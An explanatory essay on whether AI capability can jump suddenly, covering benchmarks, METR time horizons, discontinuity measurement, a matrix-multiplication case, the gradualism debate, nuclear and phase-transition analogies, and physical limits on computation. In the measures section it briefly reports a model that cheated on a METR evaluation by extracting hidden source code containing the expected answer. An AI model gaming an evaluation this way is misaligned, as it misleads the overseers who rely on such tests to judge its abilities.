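# Whether machine intelligence can jump suddenly, and how such a jump could be forecast

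## What counts as a sudden jump in machine intelligence

Machine intelligence, or artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability of computer systems to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as proving theorems, writing software or playing chess. Since the 1950s it has improved mostly in small steps, with each new system looking somewhat better than the one before. Some researchers, called gradualists, expect this to continue. They think slightly weaker AI that already matters a great deal will come before strong AI, with no large jump between them, though progress could still be fast. Other researchers expect that at some point a system will appear that is far more capable than anyone would have predicted from earlier progress. The disagreement matters in practice because a plan that relies on practising with weaker systems fails if no such systems come first.

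### Measures of machine intelligence

There is no agreed measure of machine intelligence, so researchers use partial ones. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by the share a system solves. Benchmark scores are easy to read, but they cannot exceed 100%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A far better system could hardly score higher, so neither test would reveal a further jump.

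Time horizons avoid the ceiling, at least in principle. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated reliability, often 50%. The evaluation group METR maintains the best-known series. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by METR's November 2026 figures, the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The measurements are less certain than the smooth curve suggests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A November paper by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that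 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Combined indices pool many benchmarks into one number. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Fable led on software tasks, 167 to 164. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

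People disagree about what "intelligence" means. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of self-improving AI, cites the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities, rather than the abilities it already has. A claim that machine intelligence jumped therefore needs to specify the measure used.

### Years of past progress

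AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history of technology for its bearing on AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) defines a discontinuity as one advance that pushes a measure substantially above what its past trend predicted. This definition works for any measure with a past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

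AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, it records no discontinuity when a field makes no progress for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once.

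The group records any jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the past rate, and calls it "large" if it equals a hundred years or more. It calls a discontinuity robust only where a researcher judges that the earlier data formed an established trend, since it is unsurprising for a new point to miss a line drawn through sparse or scattered data. It also excludes first appearances, such as the first scooter of a given brand, which takes the count of those scooters from zero to one and would therefore equal infinitely many years of progress. The method still requires a good deal of judgement, because a researcher has to decide whether the past trend was a straight line or an exponential, and in which year it began.

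The group's first example was computer chess. It found a jump in 2007, worth a little over five years of earlier progress, on the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008, measures it at four years of progress, and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Part of the gain arose because the testers had moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time that Deep Rybka 3, a strong new program, took the lead. Other rating lists also showed a large rise without changing hardware, so better software contributed too.

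### The choice of scale

Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line if one plots their Elo rating, the number that chess organisations use to rank players. But Elo is a logarithm. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, the underlying model gives each player a strength, the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths, and the rating is the logarithm of strength with some constants added. In the usual form, a player who is *d* points ahead has odds of

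10^(*d*/400) to 1,

with a draw counting as half a win. In 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program had a rating of 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, 2851. The gap of 51 points means odds of about 1.34 to 1, or roughly four to three.

The progress of a hypothetical program that gains exactly 50 rating points every year can correctly be described as either linear or exponential. Its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten every eight years.

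This matters for jumps because people extrapolate whatever curve they have plotted. Suppose the program starts level with its opponent and someone plots the odds, draws a straight line through the first eight years, from 1 to 10, and extends it. The line predicts odds of 19 to 1 in year sixteen, but the true odds are 100 to 1. The method above counts the difference as a discontinuity of 72 years, even though the program kept gaining its usual 50 points a year. Fitting an exponential removes the apparent jump, but with a new measure and four or five data points, it may not be obvious that an exponential is the right curve. An all-or-nothing scoring rule can also make a gradual gain look abrupt.

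### A worked example: multiplying matrices

Multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, is a case from mathematics with an unusually clear record. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to replace eight products of blocks with seven, which reduces the count to about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach, and mathematicians have been lowering the proven upper bound on it for half a century.

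The upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent fell from 2.375477 in 1990 to 2.371339 in a 2025 publication, according to a table in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026). In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.371177 with the help of an AI system that refines algorithms. OpenAI then released an AI-generated bound below 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Mathematicians soon reproduced the 9/4 bound, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

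Between 1990 and August 2026 the bound fell by 0.0043 in 36 years, or about 0.00012 a year. The drop to 9/4 was 0.1212. Dividing one by the other gives about 1,000 years of earlier progress, some 950 of them in the September step alone. The August improvement, by comparison, was worth a little over one year. The answer depends on where the trend starts:

| Start of the trend | Average fall per year to August 2026 | Size of the jump to 9/4 |
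|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 0.0077 | 16 years |
| 1990 | 0.00012 | 1,000 years |
| 2010 | 0.00016 | 770 years |
| 2021 | 0.00034 | 360 years |

The 1969 row is hard to defend, since progress plainly slowed after 1990, and every other row gives a large discontinuity. But the 2026 figure of a thousand years is so large largely because the bound had barely fallen in the preceding decades. In 1990 Coppersmith and Winograd lowered the bound by 0.1035, nearly as much as OpenAI did, yet the same calculation gives a discontinuity of little more than one year, because the bound had been falling quickly until then. Schönhage's 1981 improvement was twice the size of OpenAI's and gives a discontinuity of about 90 years.

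The jump also changes very little in practice, because the exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices become larger without limit, and leaves out the constant that multiplies the whole. If the exponent were all that mattered, the jump would cut the work for matrices with a million rows by a factor of about five, compared with about 6% for all the progress between 1990 and August 2026. But OpenAI's proof of the bound is non-constructive, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the company's October release, notes that it yields "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) does construct an explicit algorithm, but describes it as "galactic", meaning that the hidden constants are enormous. Amanov and colleagues showed that the ingredients of the proof cannot give a better bound. On 24 November OpenAI released a preprint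 arguing that no method can beat 9/4, and the company says it has also formalised this result in the proof checker Lean. If the argument holds, a condition Maier also states, the exponent cannot fall any further.

More fundamentally, the exponent is a fact about matrices, so a better bound on it shows only that some AI system was able to solve this problem, not that machine intelligence jumped a thousand years ahead. The record would leap in the same way whether the system's ability had jumped or had risen steadily until it was good enough to find the missing idea. Telling these apart requires measuring ability across many problems, which brings back the difficulties with benchmarks and indices.

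### Breaks, rates and calendar time

People who call AI progress sudden may mean that the trend breaks, that it is steep, or that a particular milestone is only a short time away. Each of these can be true without the others. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 days historically, but he saw no very large jump. By his account, progress was fast and even accelerating, but continuous. The time needed to reach a milestone depends on both the rate of progress and the distance left to cover. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took around 49 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best human, but a trend no steeper than that will reach a milestone next month if it is already close enough.

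AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of past progress and starts counting at ten years. That threshold makes sense for ship sizes and cotton gins, but it is close to useless for a measure that moves as fast as the time horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold a year. If a model released tomorrow could do tasks that take a person a year, up from a week, most people would call that a jump, but by AI Impacts' method it would be a discontinuity of only about 20 months. To reach ten years, the new model would have to complete tasks that take a person some two hundred million years. A claim that AI has shown "no discontinuity" therefore means little unless it is accompanied by the rate of progress.

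If AI does the research that produces better AI, each step may be only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts acknowledges that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to the people living through it.

People who expect jumps have another objection to arguing from smooth curves. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that extending a straight line may show how high it will be in 2027, but not which height brings which outcome in the world. A line could pass smoothly through the point at which AI no longer needs people for some crucial kind of work, and the consequences could still be abrupt. AI Impacts reasonably replies that an ability important enough to transform the economy should also produce a jump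 in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a good argument for choosing measures close to the consequences one cares about, but it does not show that today's benchmarks are such measures.

### Why it matters whether progress jumps

AI Impacts holds that two of the most feared outcomes arguably require a large discontinuity. In one, a single party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody else can check it. In the other, the outcome depends on a single deployment of a new system. A jump would remove two safeguards that exist when progress is continuous and not too fast: a rival a few months behind has a system nearly as good, and the first truly dangerous system has predecessors whose faults were visible while they were still small enough to repair.

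Progress that is fast enough can do some of the same damage as a sudden jump, even without a break in the trend. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists two such harms among the risks of self-improving AI. Larger gains per release would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems, and would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a system six months ahead has about three times the time horizon of its rival. If the doubling time shrank to one month, the same lead would mean a factor of 64. Weaker versions of the leading system would still exist at every stage, as gradualism requires, but each might be current for only a few weeks, which is less time than it usually takes to investigate a serious failure and respond to it.

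## Whether any physical law rules out a sudden jump

In September 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, argued that no law of nature keeps the first version of every new technology weak. Such a law would make gradualism easy to defend. He made the argument in a written discussion between Cotra, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and developed it in a follow-up by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. In both, Christiano defended gradualism and Yudkowsky attacked it.

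### The argument in steps

1. Suppose there is an algorithm, within reach of researchers but unlike current approaches, that can reason about science as well as people do without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the world.
2. That fact does not depend on how other technologies developed. There is no reason to expect ships or bridges to have grown in bigger leaps in a world where the algorithm exists than in a world where it does not.
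3. Physics has no quantity called "impact". What the first aircraft, the first nuclear bomb or the first general AI can do follows from the detailed workings of flight, fission and reasoning.
4. So no law of physics requires the first version of a technology to be weak compared with whatever came before it.
5. If the algorithm exists and someone finds it, the first system to use it could be far better than every earlier system.

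Bensinger accepts that the first general AI will be poor compared with later ones. He denies only that it must be unimpressive compared with earlier AI.

The argument proves that physics permits a jump, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Physics also permits a world in which no such algorithm exists, or one in which researchers reach it through a long series of small improvements. The physical limits on computation restrict how far a jump could go, but not how suddenly it could happen. Most physical quantities change continuously, but that doesn't rule out a jump either, because there is no limit to how steeply a continuous curve can depart from its past trend.

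Step 4 needs more support than step 3 gives it. A regularity can hold across many fields without appearing in any equation of physics. For example, physics has no quantity called "price", yet neighbouring shops rarely charge very different amounts for the same loaf, because customers would notice. But nuclear weapons do refute a universal law against sudden jumps, though a strong tendency against them could still hold. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and that the best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as effective.

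### Regularities that are not laws

Christiano's case rests on a tendency of this kind. He thinks that making a technology valuable usually takes a great deal of work, and that more people are already doing that work where the returns are larger. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained that, in his view, new technologies first appear as feeble prototypes, and the large effects come after years of investment. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew in 1903 but did not change the travel industry for decades. Christiano expects smooth progress in measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but would not be surprised by a leap in something almost nobody works on, such as the height flown.

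This is a claim about research and markets, so Bensinger's steps do not refute it. Yudkowsky objected to it on other grounds. The Wright Flyer flew when earlier machines had not. Anyone can now fit it into a grand story about transport, but he doubts that people at the time could have used such a story to predict it. Nate Soares, who also took part, thought much of the disagreement was about whether AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight. In Christiano's view it has, with systems like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and what remains is a long process of improvement, like the one that led to commercial aircraft. Yudkowsky expected that large insights were still missing.

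Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, offered a more general reply. If newly discovered facts rarely have a large immediate impact across a great many fields, one could treat each field as its own case, or one could infer that some unidentified common cause makes immediate impact rare and expect it to operate in AI as well. Shah saw nothing wrong with positing an unknown cause. Similarly, if a random sentence generator produces the claim that a woman named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home, you can sensibly bet against it at long odds while knowing nothing about her, but you should change your mind if you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

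Bensinger granted that this reasoning is valid but doubted that it is strong evidence. He gave the example of someone in 1800 who learns from an alien that totally new physics will one day allow a bomb that can level a city. The history of boat and building sizes would barely help that person judge whether the same bomb could destroy the Earth, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. He also compared using general base rates to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops do not sell books. In his view, we already have more specific evidence about AI, because general intelligence has transformed the world once before, through humans.

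The comparison works only if you know what kind of shop you are in, and the human precedent is less clear than Bensinger's argument requires. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work, noted that one camp thinks evolution stumbled on the core of general reasoning, while the other thinks brains merely grew past the point at which culture could accumulate, which then led to the spaceships. Shah's reply is therefore still a reason to start from a low estimate, which he put at around five per cent, and to revise it if AI turns out to involve anything like "totally new physics".

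Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, objected that Bensinger's reasoning would justify too much. Start-ups constantly announce that they are about to revolutionise an industry. Their plans often look plausible from the inside, and their success also depends on physical facts that outsiders do not know. Karnofsky gave the example of Peter Thiel, a very successful investor whose bets on physical technology had, as far as Karnofsky knew, never come close to their founders' visions. The only way he could see to take AI jumps seriously without also betting on many breakthroughs that never came was to say that general intelligence is different.

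Bensinger does say that, and his reason is that general intelligence has taken over the world once and beverages never have. The difference is real, but it mostly concerns how much AI could eventually do, which Christiano already agreed is a great deal. We can infer less from it about how good the first version will be.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Bensinger underrated history and listed three things it can still teach:

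- **Similarities between fields.** Ngo found Bensinger's argument fairly compelling here, since facts about bridges and facts about intelligence have little to do with each other. He added that there could be deep similarities nobody understands yet, and that the laws of statistics, for instance, apply in many domains.
- **Human effort and insight.** If great leaps of insight are rare, and some path to general AI does not need one, people are more likely to take that path.
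- **Biases in prediction.** If people usually overestimate how different a new technology will be from the old, they may be doing the same with AI.

Bensinger replied by returning to the bomb example. He argued that knowing leaps of insight are rare does not tell you the bomb's explosive yield on either path, and that even a little uncertain physics would be more useful than weighing possible biases against each other. He is right about the yield, but the probability of a jump also depends on which path people take, and a path made of many small insights is likely to produce weaker systems along the way. Ngo's point about insight therefore still stands, and it is probably the most useful of the three for forecasting.

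### How smooth laws produce sharp outcomes

A critical threshold is a value at which a small change in the cause produces a different kind of outcome. The standard example is a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split other atoms. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines *k* as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. A pile is subcritical if *k* is below 1, critical if it is 1, and supercritical if it is above 1.

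Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, so every pile has a weak source of neutrons. Suppose the source adds one neutron per generation. After *n* generations the pile holds the newest neutron, on average *k* descendants of the one before, *k*² descendants of the one before that, and so on:

*N* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*n*−1) = (1 − *k*^*n*) / (1 − *k*).

At *k* = 1 the sum is *n*. When *k* is below 1, the term *k*^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total settles at 1/(1 − *k*). The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) gives the same formula. At *k* = 0.99 the pile multiplies its source by at most 100, however long it runs. At *k* = 1.01 the total has no upper limit. Even with the source removed, the population grows by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, in 1,000 generations.

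| *k* | Neutrons after 100 generations | After 1,000 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.01 | 170 | 2.1 million | none |

For any fixed number of generations, *N* is a polynomial in *k*, so it changes smoothly through *k* = 1. After 100 generations, the values of *N* for the three piles still seem to follow a gradual trend. They move far apart only after many more generations.

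Enrico Fermi's team built the first critical pile layer by layer in a Chicago squash court in the autumn of 1942. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the neutron activity near the pile's centre, in counts per minute from a piece of indium foil. The count was 470 at layer 36, 1,360 at layer 45, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54, and the entry for layer 57 is "divergent". The finished pile had a *k* of about 1.0006 with every neutron absorber removed. Yudkowsky observes in *Cascades Cycles Insight* that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, it could have been a disaster for the university.

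Fermi tracked a quantity that would reach zero at the critical point, the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the activity. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and its curve, extended further, reached zero at about layer 56. Calculations made before construction were less accurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had put the multiplication factor too low by 0.003 or 0.004. That error was tiny, but at least five times the amount by which the finished pile's multiplication factor exceeded 1.

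After the reaction crossed the threshold, with the absorbers out, its intensity doubled only every minute or two. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge late, from fission products with half-lives of up to a minute, and when *k* is only slightly above 1 the reaction cannot grow without them, so it grows slowly. In one worked example in DOE's handbook, with *k* at 1.0025, the power takes 18 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. At *k* = 1.01 the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons, and the power could rise by several thousand per cent in under a second. Even there, the handbook describes a regular change in the growth rate, with no break. The reaction grows when *k* is above 1, and its speed depends on both *k* and the time each generation takes. The same would be true of AI that improves itself.

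Melting is sharp for a related reason. Physicists call a change between solid, liquid and gas a phase transition. In a simplified model, a sample of *N* water molecules is either all ice or all liquid, and at a temperature Δ*T* degrees above the melting point the odds that it is liquid are about

e^(0.0097 × *N* × Δ*T*) to 1.

The coefficient comes from the heat needed to melt ice. With a thousand molecules, the probability of finding liquid rises from 10% to 90% over about half a degree. With a gram of water, or about 3 × 10²² molecules, the same change takes about 10⁻²⁰ of a degree, which is too small for any thermometer to detect. (The model ignores surfaces, which matter a good deal in small clusters.) The curve is smooth for every finite *N* and becomes a true step only in an idealised infinite system, so no real glass of water has a strictly discontinuous melting point.

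A change can also be abrupt in one variable and slow in another. If you heat a pan of water steadily, its temperature climbs to 100 °C and stays there until the water has gone. The density drops sharply at that temperature, but the steam forms at a steady rate, and boiling the pan dry takes more than five times as long as heating the water from freezing to boiling. A critical threshold in AI would therefore cause a sudden jump in calendar time only if something pushed systems past it quickly, or if a fast process began once they had crossed it. The pile and the ice show that smooth laws allow thresholds, but only evidence about AI can show whether it has one.

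### Two nuclear discontinuities

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology tend to confuse two events. One is a single pile going from nearly inert to highly reactive when it reaches critical mass. The other is the enormous increase in explosive power from chemical to nuclear weapons. Grace points out that the first has little to do with the second. Chemical explosives also work by chain reaction. Weapons became so much more powerful because their makers switched to a natural energy source of a very different scale, with no alternatives in between.

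AI is usually compared to the pile, as Yudkowsky has done several times. Adding intelligence to a system might do little until the system can improve itself, after which one improvement leads to another faster than its builders can keep up. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the leap from conventional to nuclear weapons, and warns against inferring from that leap that AI is especially likely to arrive abruptly. Critical mass cannot explain the leap in weapons. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. Even if weapons had grown stronger steadily over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the historical rate.

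Bensinger's example of a bomb in 1800 relies on the leap between weapons, so Grace's warning applies to it. The example illustrates well what physics permits, but for it to be evidence about AI, there would have to be some reason to believe in a second, far stronger source of intelligence with nothing between it and present methods. Bensinger suggested the human brain as that source, and compared knowing about the brain to hearing that the bomb would use processes like those in the Sun. Shah replied that he did not see why the brain is a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

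A reader's comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* suggests that the first version of a technology is stronger when its builders already have the theory. The engineers of the first atomic bomb had the mathematics to calculate what a good design would yield. Thomas Savery built his steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines, and early engines were very inefficient as a result. The comment goes too far in calling the first bombs close to optimal, since by Grace's figures the best explosive of 1960 was more than a thousand times as effective as that of 1945, although much of this gain came from fusion. But the pattern is plausible, and if it holds, it favours the gradualists, because engineers have so far developed neural networks largely by trial and error, ahead of the theory.

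Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, expects progress to accelerate wildly once AI helps to improve AI. But he finds that in the technologies people have explored so far, including past computer science, advances are spread over enough contributors for their sum to be fairly smooth. He considers a massive algorithmic leap, without weaker predecessors, just as self-improvement gets going to be a "separate, additional miracle", and he applies a large probability penalty to it.

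The penalty is fair if a great leap and the arrival of general AI are independent events. They may not be, since a great leap could bring about general AI, and Shulman acknowledges that milestones are disproportionately likely to fall during an unusually favourable stretch of progress. Suppose a field advances in a hundred steps, of which 99 raise ability by one unit each and one raises it by 99 units. Leaps are only 1% of the steps, but the one leap covers half of the total gain and therefore half of all possible milestones. The size of the penalty thus depends on how much of total progress comes from leaps, and estimating it from the number of leaps can be badly misleading.

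Christiano also thought the relevant question was how much progress comes from unpredictable innovations or small groups, rather than from scaling up and many small pieces of ordinary work. He conceded that one recent case, the transformer, was evidence against his view. By his reading of the paper that introduced it, this network design, which modern language models use, matched earlier systems with about a hundredth of the computing power on English-to-German translation and about a tenth on English-to-French. He expected gains of that size to become rarer as the field grew, and Yudkowsky expected more of them.

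## How far physical and mathematical limits lie above present machines

The laws of physics allow a sudden jump, but they also limit how much a machine can compute with a given amount of energy, matter and space. The gap between present machines and such limits, called the headroom, varies greatly from one limit to another. Chips could become millions of times more energy-efficient before reaching the thermodynamic limit, while the best methods for sorting a list are already within a few per cent of the mathematical limit.

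### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Erasing a bit releases heat because the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the difference between the two cases has to survive somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) reports that experimenters have demonstrated this principle with particles suspended in fluid and with nanoscale magnets.

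Ordinary logic gates erase information too. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate "forgets" which, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) puts it. If all four input pairs are equally likely, an AND gate loses about 1.2 bits per operation on average.

### An AI chip and the Landauer limit

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and rounding the result to 8 bits takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so the operation erases 8 bits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, allows a little extra for intermediate steps and estimates about ten bit erasures per operation. By that estimate, no irreversible computer at room temperature could exceed about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

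NVIDIA's specifications for its 2026 Rubin processor list 40,000 of these processors in a 100-megawatt data centre, with a combined peak of 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second.

1. Dividing by 10⁸ watts gives 7 × 10¹² operations per joule.
2. Each operation therefore uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules.
3. That is the minimum cost of about 50 million bit erasures.
4. At ten erasures per operation, the data centre uses about five million times the Landauer minimum.

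Much of this excess is hard to remove from chips of the present kind. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient CMOS, the standard chip technology, could become. Random heat would keep flipping a bit held by an energy barrier of only *kT* ln 2, so a reliable switch probably needs ten to a hundred times as much energy. Even a very economical 4-bit multiplier has some 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation, and control circuits could raise the number to 3,000. Charging the wires also takes energy, and shrinking the transistors barely reduces the energy per centimetre of wire. The paper's order-of-magnitude estimate of the maximum is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than the chips of 2023.

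The efficiency of these processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. A five-million-fold gap is a little over 22 doublings, so the Landauer limit is about 60 years away at that rate. If someone closed the whole gap overnight, AI Impacts' method would record a discontinuity of about 60 years, less than the 100 years the group calls large. A large discontinuity in this measure would therefore require a way around Landauer's limit.

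### Comparison with the human brain

The brain runs on about 20 watts. One Rubin processor's share of the data centre's power is 2,500 watts, as much as 125 brains use. Comparing how much they compute per joule is much harder, because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. A chip's designers define its operations, but there is no such definition for a brain, so researchers must first decide what to count.

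| What counts as one operation | Brain operations per second | Per joule | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal at one synapse | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 0.7 times |
| Forethought's estimate for learning | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 7 times |
| A hundred steps for each synaptic signal | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 70 times |
| One chemical bond made or broken | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700,000 times |

The synapse figures assume 10¹⁴ connections that each carry about one signal a second. Forethought assumes that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ a second over thirty years. The chemical figure follows the approach in Reilly and Lloyd (2025); *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* counts a biological operation whenever a molecular bond forms or breaks. Much of that chemistry only keeps cells alive, but counting one operation per synaptic signal leaves out any computing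 inside the neuron.

These estimates differ by a factor of a million because people disagree about how much detail a simulation could leave out and still think. Even a perfect simulation would show only how much computation the brain's method takes, and more efficient methods may exist. For example, a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes several minutes, and their brain uses several thousand joules in that time, while a chip needs far less than a millionth of a joule.

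Reilly and Lloyd compare the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts used in training a large language model, and conclude that digital methods are less efficient by a factor of 10⁵. But they are comparing one brain with the training of a model that can serve millions of people. Once trained, a model with 65 billion parameters uses about one joule per token (a word or part of a word), according to *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025). A person talking at normal speed produces about three tokens a second, or one for every six joules of brain energy. This comparison unfairly favours the machine, since the speaker's brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling posture, and many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The brain proves that 20 watts is enough for human-level thought, but we can't infer from this how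 far chips fall short.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and in principle it can work without releasing any heat. An AND gate can be made reversible by keeping its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for instance, passes two of its three inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if both of those are 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two.

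The saved inputs accumulate, though, and erasing them would release all the heat that the gates had avoided releasing. Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. In his method, the computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. This returns every intermediate bit to its starting value without erasing anything. Any computation can work this way if there is time and memory for the extra steps.

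A computer can avoid wasting energy entirely only by running infinitely slowly. Tkachenko calculated how much energy faster operation requires in a neural network made of physical parts that behave like springs. If the input changes slowly, the network stays close to its lowest-energy state and wastes almost no energy. If the input changes quickly, the parts lag behind, and halving the time doubles the minimum energy needed. In simulations of a small network that read handwritten digits, the energy used came within 4% of this minimum. At the fastest useful speed, a large network would need about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token, against a Landauer minimum of about 10⁻⁸ joules for ordinary digital hardware. These figures leave out control, measurement and error correction, which account for most of the energy used in real machines. The analysis also doesn't cover attention, the part of a language model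 that relates words to one another.

The other energy loss comes from correcting errors, because a computer has to expel the unwanted information as heat. If each operation fails with a small probability *ε*, Reilly and Lloyd's formula gives a loss of about *kT* × *ε* ln(1/*ε*) per operation. With one failure in ten billion, this is 10⁻²⁹ joules, about 300 million times less than one erasure. So Landauer's limit is not the final limit on efficiency. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones, but Ho and colleagues left them out of their estimate because using them would require substantially redesigning the chip.

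### Speed, memory and distance

Energy also limits how quickly a physical system can change. By a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to reach a completely distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, treated each such change as one logical operation, which gives a maximum of

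2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second.

A one-kilogram computer that turned its entire mass into usable energy could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion failed, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

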